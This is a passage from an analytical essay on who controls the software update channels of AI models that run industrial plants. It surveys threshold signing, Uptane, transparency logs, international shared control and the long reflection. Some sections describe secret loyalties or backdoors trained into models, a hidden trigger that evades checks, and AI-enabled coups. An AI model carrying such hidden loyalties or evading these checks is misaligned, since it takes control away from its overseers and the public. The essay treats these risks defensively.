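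In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was an older bus from VDL, a Dutch company. Ruter found that Yutong could use the mobile network to update its bus's software, diagnose faults, and access the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

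Ruter had no evidence that Yutong had ever misused this access, and most modern vehicles allow similar access. Yutong replied that it follows the law wherever it operates, uses the data for maintenance and stores European customers' data in Germany. This reply addresses privacy more than control, because the data can be stored in Frankfurt while the people who can send an update work in China, where the law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work.

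Removing the SIM card would isolate the bus, but it would also end remote updates. Ruter instead planned to put stricter security requirements in future contracts and develop locally controlled firewalls. It also wanted to delay incoming updates long enough to examine them. Engineers can learn more from examining a bus's ordinary software than from examining a model's weights.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which later wrote to Anthropic, issued a rule on connected vehicles, meaning vehicles that exchange data with outside networks. The rule bans the import or sale of passenger vehicles whose connection or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The ban applies to software from model year 2027 and to connection hardware from model year 2030. It does not cover buses or heavy trucks, so it would not have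 applied to the bus that Ruter tested.

The rule exempts software written before March 17, 2026, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. A carmaker can therefore keep old Chinese code but must take over the updates. The Bureau evidently considered continuing control over the code a greater danger than anything already in it, but it may have underestimated the risk of hidden functions planted years ago.

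Like the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, the rule does not require proof that a supplier intends harm. This makes it easy to enforce, but it also excludes suppliers that would never have done anything wrong and reduces competition. If every country applied it to operator models, each would need its own developer, or at least one from an ally. Relying on an ally is also risky. Foreign companies, including those in countries friendly to the United States, lost Fable on the same evening as everyone else, and their governments had no say.

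### Executives and staff with release rights

Someone inside the company can also misuse the channel. An engineer could do so if able to publish a release without a colleague's approval, as the person who altered Grok's instructions in May 2025 did. The chief executive could do so through an order that would look like normal business. Logs and access rules catch an engineer who bypasses the process much more easily than an executive who uses it. Anyone who buys the company gets the same authority, and the plants might not learn of a change in priorities until it appears in a release.

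The most developed argument about such people is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They start by observing that nobody seizes or keeps power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to keep things running, and these people can refuse. If AI systems could do most of this work, one person or a small group might no longer need those people's cooperation.

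Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three features of advanced AI that make this more likely. Leaders could deploy systems that are openly loyal to them, as when a head of state insists that military AI obey him personally. Someone could also train a secret loyalty into systems that seem to serve everybody, and those systems could pass it on to later generations of AI that they help build. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons or break into computers. The paper considers heads of state and military officials as well as company executives.

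A secret loyalty built into the software could greatly reduce the number of people needed to carry out an improper order at the 400 plants. Suppose the order is to stop producing a medicine until a government gives in to some demand, and five people at each plant would have to carry it out. If each of those 2,000 people had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the plan beforehand, it would almost certainly come out. If six people at the developer could put the same behaviour into a release, the chance that none of them would expose it, at the same odds, is about 94 percent. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures show only how strongly the result depends on the number of people involved.

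The argument assumes AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which is far harder than adjusting a reactor. As long as people work at the plants, they can switch the model off, and someone who controls only the chemical industry would still face the police and the army. Control of industry would give them a means of blackmail, but much less power than a government has. The paper's scenarios are much more convincing where the AI runs weapons, or where the same few models also do the work of the police and the civil service.

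Secret loyalties may also be harder to create than the argument implies. A model that must behave normally until it recognizes the right moment for a coup needs subtler training than one that reacts to a fixed reference number. But such training is hard to detect, and a conspirator with the developer's best staff and computers would have more chances to get it right than an outside attacker.

Competition between developers offers some protection, since a loyal model from one company would meet rival models from others. This fails if one company pulls far ahead, or if one government can direct them all. The Fable case suggests that AI executives are still well within the state's reach, because Anthropic complied within hours with an order it considered mistaken. This is reassuring for anyone who worries mainly about executives, but it also means that a single letter from an official can affect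 what hundreds of millions of people use.

The remedies have drawbacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties and to give several parties access to the most capable systems. Wider access makes a monopoly on those systems harder, but it also gives more people dangerous abilities, which is what the Commerce Department was trying to prevent in June. If models are to refuse unlawful orders, somebody has to decide in advance which orders those are, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on this even for two narrow uses. The usual defence inside a company is to require several people to approve each release, but it does little if they all answer to the same executive.

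### Who holds power under each arrangement

How much any of these people can do to a plant depends on where the model runs and who installs its updates. The cloud company's power is easy to overlook. In July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy from email and other services it had paid for. The European Union had just sanctioned Nayara, which is partly Russian-owned, but India had not adopted the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The refinery could run without email, but a refinery whose operator model ran on Microsoft's servers might have had to stop.

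The table compares four arrangements. The last column refers to the government of the supplier's home country.

| Arrangement | Supplier | Cloud company | Plant owner | Supplier's home government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier hosts the model on rented servers | Can change or stop it at any time | Can stop it by cutting off the supplier | Can switch to manual control or another supplier | Can stop it everywhere with one order and bargain for changes |
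| Cloud company hosts it and the supplier has no access | Can offer or withhold new versions | Can stop it or replace the version | Can stay on a version while the cloud company keeps it | Can block new versions, and can stop the model if the cloud company is also under its authority |
| On-premises copy with automatic updates | Can change it at the next update | Can delay updates if it runs the update servers | Can turn the updater off | Can block updates or press the supplier to send a particular one |
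| On-premises copy that plant staff update by hand | Can only offer new versions | Has no direct control | Decides what to install and when | Can block new versions, but the old one keeps running |

The Pentagon's use of Claude was close to the second arrangement, and the department did much of the testing itself, so the claim that Anthropic could shut the model off mid-operation did not hold up. The ordinary customers who lost Fable were in the first arrangement or something near it, since Anthropic also sold the model through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and access ended there too.

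Under all four arrangements, a plant's own government can give the owner orders, sending an inspector if necessary. Only the first gives a foreign government an equally direct way to stop the plant. If 300 of the 400 plants are outside the developer's home country, their owners have reason to prefer the fourth arrangement, and the governments of those owners have reason to encourage them. But if those governments later agreed to stop production of the compound, they would have to rely on 300 owners to install the version that won't make it.

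## Dividing control of the channel among several parties

An executive, a government or an intruder can misuse an update channel most easily when one company controls all of it. Engineers have therefore designed update systems in which several parties must agree before a new version reaches anyone. These designs come from ordinary software and cars, but most of their parts would also work for the 400 plants.

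### The Update Framework

In August 2008, intruders broke into the server that signed official software for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. Fedora's staff could not be sure that the secret key was still safe. They sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which anyone who had stolen the old key could also have done. Around the same time, intruders got into a signing system at the Linux company Red Hat and signed several malicious files. Red Hat believes the intruders never obtained the key, which was in special hardware, but they did not need it as long as they could make the hardware sign files.

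Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that an update system should survive the loss of a key. They designed The Update Framework (TUF), which divides approval of an update among four roles with separate keys. The table uses the current role names from TUF's *Roles and metadata*.

| Role | What it approves | Recommended keys | What an attacker gains from this role alone |
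|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that count for every role | Several, offline and rarely used | Full control, including malicious updates |
| Targets | The genuine files and their hashes | Several | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | Which lists of files belong together | One is usually enough | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | One, used automatically | Can hide new versions for a limited time |

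A computer using TUF installs a file only if the signed lists from all these roles agree. To send the 400 plants a malicious model, an attacker would need the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together, or enough root keys to replace the others. If the developer notices that a targets key has been stolen, the root holders can sign a new list of trusted keys without it. But if the attacker has enough root keys, the developer can recover only by reaching the plants through another trusted channel.

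TUF also protects against attackers who send old versions. Each list has an expiry date, and the plant's computer rejects any list older than the last one it saw. An attacker who keeps resending last month's genuine lists can hide a new version only until one of them expires. In a working TUF system whose status Thomson Reuters (2026) publishes, the timestamp expires after about a week and the root list after about a year. However, an attacker who can set a computer's clock back may be able to evade the expiry dates. Mathewson (2009) explained that, with TUF's predecessor, someone who took over the main download server could at worst block updates, and that users could detect this.

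TUF leaves the response to an expired list or a failed check up to each system. A plant should probably keep running its current model and alert the staff. If it stopped instead, anyone who could cut its internet connection for long enough could shut it down.

### How much a threshold helps

For the root and targets roles, Samuel and colleagues recommend *threshold signing*, a rule that an update is valid only if at least *m* of *n* key holders sign it. Suppose five people hold keys to the operator model's releases, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of having lost control of the key to the same attacker. With a single key, the attacker could approve a release 5 percent of the time. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance is

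10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent. The three terms cover the cases in which the attacker has exactly three, four or five keys, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five.

A stricter rule also makes it easier to block a release that the plants need. Under a 4-of-5 rule, for example, no release can be approved while two or more holders are unavailable.

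| Rule | Attacker can approve a release | Needed release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring four of the five signatures instead of three makes a malicious release almost 40 times less likely and a blocked one almost 20 times more likely. With monthly releases, a 4-of-5 rule has a 24 percent chance of blocking at least one in a given year. Usually the release only has to wait for somebody to come back from holiday, but if attackers are using a flaw that costs each plant $50,000 a day, as in the earlier example, a three-day delay costs the fleet $60 million.

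The 5 percent figure is invented, and Samuel and colleagues warn that this kind of risk "cannot be clearly quantified". The assumption that the holders fail independently is even more doubtful. Keys stored on the same computer are no safer than a single key, and a fault in one key-making program can weaken every key it makes. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend storing the keys separately and making them with different programs.

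Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has five key holders, and its instructions require signatures from three of them by default. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) names the first five holders. Two worked at Red Hat and the others at Google, New York University and Purdue University. They would create their keys on small hardware devices during a live stream, and the project would regularly bring in new holders. If Red Hat had directed both its employees to sign, it would have needed only one more holder. All four institutions are American, so one government could have put pressure on every holder's employer.

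A developer can avoid the first problem by requiring signatures from two separate groups. Suppose a release needs signatures from two of three holders at the developer and two of three outsiders, perhaps from a testing body, an association of plant owners and a foreign regulator. At the same 5 percent chance per holder, an attacker could approve a release about 0.005 percent of the time, slightly more often than under 4-of-5. But if the developer's chief executive ordered all three of its holders to sign, two outsiders would still have to sign too.

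TUF does not require any of this. In the Thomson Reuters system, one person's signature is enough for both the root and targets roles.

### Uptane and the check inside the vehicle

A carmaker often wants to send each car a different combination of software and to change it at short notice. This requires keeping keys on a networked server, where they are easier to steal. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced manufacturers to choose between customizing updates on demand and withstanding a break-in.

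Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, uses two repositories. The image repository keeps a list of every genuine file, signed with offline keys. The director repository looks up which computers a particular car contains and signs instructions for that car with online keys. The car's main computer compares the instructions with the list and installs a file only if its name, length and hashes match in both.

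An intruder who takes over only the director therefore cannot make this computer install a file that isn't on the image repository's list, but can still do damage with genuine files. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack in which the director orders new versions that do not work together, which could make the car fail. Cars send back signed reports of what each of their computers has installed, so the manufacturer can at least detect when only some of a car's computers received an update.

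Small computers in a car may not have the memory for both lists, so Uptane lets them check only the director's. Uptane's deployment guide warns that an attacker with the director's targets key and a way to reach these computers could make them install malware. A plant has room for better computers, so it could require every machine between the model and the control system to check both lists.

In the fleet, the director could choose the four plants that receive a release first. If the developer ran the image repository and an association of plant owners ran the director, neither could install a new version alone. Uptane also allows more complicated arrangements, such as requiring several parties to sign the same file. But a carmaker normally manages both repositories, so although the split protects drivers against an intruder who takes over one of them, it doesn't protect them against the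 carmaker.

### When every holder signs the same corrupted build

TUF's designers assumed that the developer's internal processes were secure, and the Uptane standard does not cover attacks on the system that builds the software. SolarWinds was compromised by such an attack. Requiring five signatures instead of one would not have exposed the altered update, because all five would have been genuine.

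Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an intruder has corrupted the build of a new operator model, and that all five holders sign whatever the build produces. The total chance of a malicious release is then about 1.1 percent under 3-of-5 and 1.0 percent under 4-of-5. Requiring more signatures cannot reduce it below 1 percent unless the holders check something before they sign.

The holders of the signing keys can check an update to ordinary software by rebuilding it. Each holder compiles the same source code on a separate computer and signs only if the result is identical to the proposed release. If a release needs signatures from three of five holders, an intruder would have to corrupt at least three of their computers in the same way. If each computer had an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupted, the risk of this would be about 0.12 percent. Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software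 Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, built this kind of check into an update system for the Debian operating system.

Two training runs do not give identical weights even when nobody has tampered with them, so the holders could only look for large differences in behaviour and could easily miss a hidden response to one reference number. Repeating the training would also be expensive. If five holders each repeated a $50,000 fine-tuning run, they would add $250,000 to the cost of the release, or $625 per plant. Repeating a $100 million training run for the underlying model five times would cost $1.25 million per plant.

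Even if the holders repeated the training perfectly, they would not catch an intruder who had altered the training data, because they would all train on the same bad examples and get the same hidden behaviour. They would have to examine the data as well, which may be feasible for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but not for the enormous collection of text used to train the underlying language model. A sensible compromise might be to review the fine-tuning data, repeat only the fine-tuning, and check that the compressed weights match exactly, though the plants would still have to trust the developer for the underlying model.

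### Public logs of releases

A developer, or someone with its keys, could also send one plant a different version of an update from the one everyone else gets. A *transparency log*, a public record that its operator can add to but can't alter unnoticed, makes this hard to hide.

The log contains a hash of every release. The operator hashes these together in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single number remains. Changing any old entry would change this number. To prove that a release is among 1,000 entries, the operator sends only about ten hashes, one for each round of pairing. In *Papaya* (2021), a design for training a model on data from many users' devices, each device uses such a proof to check that the program handling its data is in the log, and stops if the proof fails. Outside auditors request the log's latest number in the same way as the devices, so they see the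 same record.

A dishonest operator might keep two logs and show one only to the plant it wants to deceive. The 400 plants could catch this by comparing their final numbers. Hof and Carle propose entering each log's number in another log run by a separate operator. They tested their system by replaying more than 3,000 Debian updates from two years and found many irregularities.

Apple has used a public log for Private Cloud Compute, a group of remote servers that handle AI requests from its devices. According to Willison (2024), Apple promised when it announced the system that a device would send data only to servers proven to be running publicly listed software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools with which outsiders can check the log and download each release. A plant using a hosted operator model could likewise send orders only to servers proven to be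 running a listed version.

Such a log would make it much harder to send one plant a secret update, even on a government's orders. The plant would reject the special version if it was missing from the log, and if it was listed, the other owners could ask why. A ten-minute substitution like the one at AOMEI would either fail the check or leave a permanent entry. But a log would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because customers who downloaded the altered update all received the same file.

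Somebody also has to inspect the releases. *Contour* (2017), another log design, has independent monitors test each release for malware. The developer of an operator model would not want to publish its weights, so the shared evaluator described earlier could test its releases instead.

### Different rules for adding and removing a limit

If the developer wrongly removes the limit on the groundwater pollutant, the damage may last for decades, but if it wrongly adds a limit, the plants may lose only some orders. The key holders might therefore let any two of the five add a limit but require four to remove one. By the earlier figures, an attacker could then remove the limit only 0.003 percent of the time, and the holders could almost always add one they needed.

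Uptane already lets the director withdraw a faulty version immediately with its online keys, while approving a new file requires the offline ones. Kuppusamy and colleagues point out that a captured director could use this power to return cars to old software with known flaws. They therefore assume that a car refuses to install an older version unless the manufacturer has changed that setting.

The plant's computer has to recognize whether a change adds or removes a limit. It can do this with the short checking program described earlier, which has a list of approved recipes. Deleting a recipe adds a limit, and inserting one removes a limit. New weights may do both at once, and nobody can tell by reading them, so every change to the weights would need four signatures. Changes to some simple numerical limits are also ambiguous. Lowering a reactor's maximum temperature tightens a limit, but in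 some processes it lets unreacted ingredients build up, and they may then react all at once.

An order to stop production can cause an accident in a running plant, even though it may look like the safest change. A reaction that gives off heat, for example, may need cooling and stirring until it has finished. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sudden stops leads to an accident. If two holders can stop all 400 plants at once, a single order has a 33 percent chance of causing at least one accident. An attacker who has a grudge or wants to create a shortage would also need only two keys, and would have them 2.3 percent of the time.

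The holders could make the easy order much less dangerous by limiting what it does. It might let each plant finish its current batch and then refuse new orders for the compound, while the safety system and the people on site would still control emergency shutdowns. Under Uptane, installation should similarly wait for safe conditions, such as a parked car. The order could also lapse after two weeks unless four holders renewed it, so that two captured keys could not close the plants permanently. But a necessary order would also lapse if two honest holders were unavailable when it came up for renewal.

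### Sharing control among governments

Key holders in the same company or country can come under the same pressure. The most detailed proposal for spreading control more widely is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

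One model for sharing control is Intelsat, an international organization that countries founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat proves governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. But a satellite network is much easier to share than AI model weights, because no country can copy a satellite and run it secretly at home.

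The AGI project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Founders' votes would depend on their shares, and companies that bought shares could not vote. Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what basic principles it should follow. Each would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need the agreement of at least five other founders to pass one.

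Most other decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Forethought intends this because it thinks limiting other countries to a say in a few decisions makes the project more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic. Control of an update channel would then depend on whether a new version counts as a major decision. If only the first deployment does, the United States could later change the model by itself through ordinary updates. But six governments would have to agree before anyone could fix a fault if every edit to the instructions counts.

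Forethought also wants, if technically feasible, to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. One way would be to split the secret key. Suppose the key is the number 7, and three holders each get one point on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and find the key where it crosses *x* = 0. One point alone fits every possible key. A curve with more bends can require six holders out of nine in the same way.

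This protects the weights in storage better than in use. A computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches, in case the US government tried to take full control.

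The project's easiest possible stop rule would let each leader use a switch alone. If each of the nine governments had an independent 5 percent chance of misusing its switch over some period, the chance that at least one would do so is 37 percent. If the 400 plants relied on a hosted model in those data centres, a quarrel between two governments could stop them all. Requiring two or three governments to act together would reduce this risk, but would also give the United States more time to cut off their access.

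Forethought concedes that an international project could be slower than a purely American one and make secrets harder to protect. The project would also exclude most of the world from the founding group. It is a better check on Washington than sole American control, but the founders are close allies, so they would probably not be as independent as these figures assume.

### Shared approval in practice

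It is hard to say how far AI laboratories and industrial suppliers had moved toward shared approval of their releases by late 2026. The Pentagon's approval of each new version of Claude partly resembled this, because neither side could install an update alone. But the arrangement only gave the Pentagon a veto over its own copies, and gave no one outside Anthropic a vote on the versions that other customers received.

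In June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, but this was also weaker than shared approval. Officials could object to a release sooner, but Anthropic would not need their signature to go ahead. A single plant owner would be unlikely to get even early access, so the 400 owners would probably have to negotiate together to get a say in what the developer releases.

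## Using update channels to hold industry to a civilization-wide restraint

The limit on the groundwater pollutant covers one compound, and legislators could drop it once chemists found a way to clean the water. Some philosophers have proposed a much larger restraint that would cover every irreversible step humanity might take and could last for centuries. If AI models ran most of industry, an update channel would be an obvious way to enforce it.

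### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then work out what kind of future would be best before making major irreversible changes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces passages in which Ord guesses that this period of reflection would be worth centuries or more. He compares it to the Renaissance and expects life and progress in most areas to continue. People could act without a final answer, as long as they were confident enough about the general direction before each bold step.

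William MacAskill, another philosopher, makes a similar proposal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points out that people in the past were often confident and badly wrong about morality. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill suspects people today are making mistakes just as serious. He wants to avoid *value lock-in*, an event that makes a single value system last for an extremely long time (his definition, quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). Humanity might cause one by settling other star systems under today's rules, or by letting a dominant AI carry out fixed instructions. Since civilization could last millions of years, MacAskill thinks many centuries of thought would be a small sacrifice. In interviews he has suggested 10,000 years, or even a million.

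The proposal would have to be much more specific before a factory could follow it. A narrow version might forbid a short list of products, such as ships for settling other star systems, self-copying factories that nobody could recall, and weapons able to end civilization. Even this list would be hard to apply at the 400 plants. The propellant for a settlement ship might also launch weather satellites, so the rule would have to depend on the buyer's purpose or the quantity.

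A broad version of the restraint would forbid any change that is very hard to reverse. The economist Robin Hanson called this proposal "spectacularly bad" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), which is excerpted at length in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes, such as the spread of cars, that people could reverse only at enormous cost. In his view, preventing such changes for centuries would require coordination so intrusive that it would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the restraint required a strong consensus, a small group could block that decision, and the restraint might continue forever. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible.

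In the discussion below those excerpts, one participant suggests that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Another replies that the difference is just how much effort reversal takes, since with enough effort people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a related point about growth in *Liberalism Forever*. At 3 percent a year, the economy would be more than 350 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for radical change would have to block even modest growth, or the change would arrive before it had finished preparing.

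An update channel would make holding industry still much less intrusive at each site than Hanson supposes, because a release that capped every plant's output at this year's level would reach all of them overnight. This weakens one of his objections but strengthens another, since a static society that is easier to maintain is more likely to become permanent. Ord's expectation that most progress would continue fits the narrow version of the restraint much better, and that version is the more reasonable one to test.

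Even the narrow version faces an objection that EA Forum's *Long reflection* attributes to Hanson and to Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. The objection is that nearly eliminating the risk of extinction would itself require irreversible decisions, on matters such as global governance and space, that the reflection was supposed to postpone. Giving one channel authority over all industry might well be such a decision.

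### The case for the channel

The best argument for using update channels is that the alternatives need the cooperation of so many people for so long. Suppose a resident inspector watched each of the 400 plants for a century, and a new one took over every ten years. That makes 4,000 inspectors. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that none of them ever did would be about 2 percent. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $4 billion. A developer that spent $20,000 on checking the limit in every monthly release would spend $24 million over the same century. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones on the cost of removing a limit.)

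The channel could also apply the limit to all competitors on the same night. Treaties and industry codes often fail because nobody wants to go first. An owner may be willing to give up a dangerous product but fear that a rival will keep selling it. If the same release binds both, neither loses customers to the other.

People could correct the limit as they learned more, which matters because the restraint is meant to give them time to learn. If chemists showed in the twentieth year that a forbidden reaction was harmless, the developer could allow it at every plant within days, without sending crews to remove anything.

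Finally, a limit in a plant's control model doesn't restrict speech. MacAskill wants free debate and a wide variety of political experiments during the reflection, and people can still argue that a plant should make a product when its control model refuses to. This holds only if the developer doesn't apply the same restraint to models that answer people's questions.

### Coverage

The channel reaches only plants that use the developer's model and accept updates. An owner could switch to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model, and an engineer with some computing power can fine-tune away its refusals. A large company could train its own model. Many plants could also run on conventional automation, as most do today.

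The suspension of Claude Fable 5 had the same weakness because, according to Anthropic, rival models could already find the same flaws. The Australian Institute of International Affairs commentary *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concludes that governments should focus on controlling the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it. For industry, this would mean limiting the dangerous product for every producer, whatever software they run.

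The effect of a few uncovered plants depends on the product, as it does with a single owner who cheats. If 40 plants outside the fleet could also make the groundwater pollutant, and they did not expand, the limit would still prevent about nine-tenths of the pollution. But the long reflection is mainly about steps that need to happen only once. If each of those 40 plants had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping somebody take such a step, the chance of at least one doing so within a century would be 33 percent.

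Large projects are easier to stop. A ship for settling another star system would need thousands of specialized parts and materials, and if covered plants made nearly all of one essential item, the builders would be unable to finish the ship. The narrow restraint could therefore work with partial coverage against a huge engineering project, but not against a dangerous microbe or poison that one plant could make alone.

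Coverage would probably also shrink over time, because using a chokepoint rewards those who get around it. If the restraint lasted a century, plants outside the fleet could build capacity the whole time. To prevent this, governments would have to require every plant to use an approved model and send inspectors to find the plants that didn't.

### Durability over decades

A company's promise to keep a limit can't outlast the company. A developer with a 2 percent chance each year of failing or changing its mind would have about a 36 percent chance of still keeping the limit after 50 years. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values. He adds that software can last too, but "it consistently rots".

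*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI could change this. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is technically feasible, and leave open whether anyone would do it.

The argument begins with storage. If a computer keeps three copies of its data and uses the majority value, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per copy falls to about 3 in a million, and five copies reduce it to about 1 in 100 million. This works only when errors are independent, so the institution would keep copies in distant places and replace any that a fire or earthquake destroyed. It could store whole minds this way, including AI systems that had spent a long time learning how its founders wanted their rules interpreted. Unlike a written law, such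 a mind could answer questions about inventions the founders never imagined.

The institution would also have to keep acting on its goal. Human organizations have trouble with this because their members die, retire and want things for themselves. AI systems would not age, but they would have to keep learning about a changing world, and what they learned might shift their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several remedies. The institution could often reset its working systems to a tested state. For a difficult case, it could run an untouched copy of the original system, or give several copies different briefings and have them decide together. If some line of argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress entirely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the argument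 about storage solid and the argument about values less certain.

The developer of the operator model could already copy part of this plan by keeping the weights that first contained the limit and, fifty years later, asking that old version whether a new compound falls under the rule. But somebody would have to explain fifty years of chemistry to the old model, and could mislead it into giving the answer they wanted. Today's models are also much less reliable than the AGI assumed in the argument.

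Regular replacement can remove the limit by accident. A developer that releases a new version every month will release 600 in 50 years, and each one has to carry the limit. If each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it, the chance of at least one loss is 45 percent. If comparing each release with the old version catches 99 of every 100 losses, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 0.6 percent. Routine checking could therefore keep a well-defined limit in place for decades, as long as some organization keeps doing it and wants the limit to last.

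### Resistance to capture

Some people will not want that, because someone could capture the channel. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that intruders, a government or the developer's own executives capture it. The chance of at least one capture would be 39 percent over 50 years and 87 percent over 200. To keep the 200-year risk below 5 percent, the annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 3,900. Threshold signing can reduce the chance that someone steals enough keys to sign an update, but nobody has guarded such a system for that long.

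The annual risk would probably also rise as the channel came to control more of industry. An intruder who captures a channel for one compound gains a product to sell, but one who captures the channel for all of industry could blackmail every country that depends on it, which would justify much more effort. Once models also do the work of soldiers and officials, the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* would add to this risk.

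Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deal with capture by assuming that the institution has no military or economic rival. It could then use few resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing institution or leaving to settle empty parts of space. This would enforce most of the narrow restraint. But an institution that strong could just as easily enforce any other rule.

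In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection could bring about the value lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger, although MacAskill does acknowledge a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that such a power would arise in liberal democracies, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist largely to stop any one group from dominating for good. They see no obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution in such countries. This is somewhat reassuring about capture, but it also means that a restraint would have to survive without a single enforcer, while several governments could each try to take over part of the channel.

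### Legitimacy of whoever sets the limit

Somebody has to decide what the 400 plants may not make. If the developer decides alone, a private company is making law for people who never elected it. The Commerce Department at least answers to an elected president, but the countries that host the 300 plants outside the United States would have no say in its decisions. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) favours institutions that take the far future into account, but acknowledges that doing so seems at first to conflict with freedom, legitimacy and democracy.

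Legislatures could set the limit, leaving the developer only to carry it out. Each country could pass a law that names the forbidden products, and courts could hear complaints from plant owners. But a law that binds people for a century binds many who were not yet born when it passed, so a legitimate arrangement would have to let their representatives withdraw. A right to withdraw makes the limit fairer but reduces its coverage as countries leave. If 30 countries took part and each had a 1 percent chance per year of leaving, the chance that all 30 would still be there after ten years is only 5 percent.

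Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that countries that distrust one another could commit themselves by jointly designing AI systems whose goals reflect a compromise, then giving those systems the power to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib ask why anyone would want this. Contracts, laws and elections already provide commitments of various strengths and lengths, and a government that isn't sure what it will want in 50 years has good reason to choose a weaker one.

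They also question whether the long reflection needs a new institution. Liberal societies, they argue, have debated what is valuable for centuries and revised their conclusions. An AI could join this debate by proposing policies and defending them in public, but people should remain free to reject its conclusions. In an interview also quoted in MichaelA's collection, Ord calls current political discourse very poor and hopes for a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. A vote in 30 legislatures next year would be very unlikely to meet that standard, so any limit it produced should be easy to change.

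The ease of imposing limits through an update channel is a problem for legitimacy. Legislators who need inspectors, courts and a budget have to persuade many people before a limit takes effect, and opponents have many chances to object. A limit that the developer can add overnight may skip this process. Legislators could restore some of it by requiring public notice of each limit, a waiting period and a right of appeal before the developer changes the model.

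### Revisability

An update channel that allows people to correct a limit also allows them to remove it, and blocking removal can leave a mistaken limit in place. Cryptography can't resolve this conflict, because a good correction and a harmful removal may be the same change to the same file. Only people can judge which it is, and they will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose legislators review the limit every ten years, or ten times a century. Each review has some chance of lifting the limit if the limit is good, and a higher chance if it is a mistake. The table shows what happens under four rules, from an easy vote to a sealed channel. The chances per review are invented.

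| Rule for lifting the limit | Chance per review of lifting a good limit | Chance per review of lifting a mistaken one | Good limit survives the century | Mistaken limit survives the century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 50% | 35% | 0.1% |
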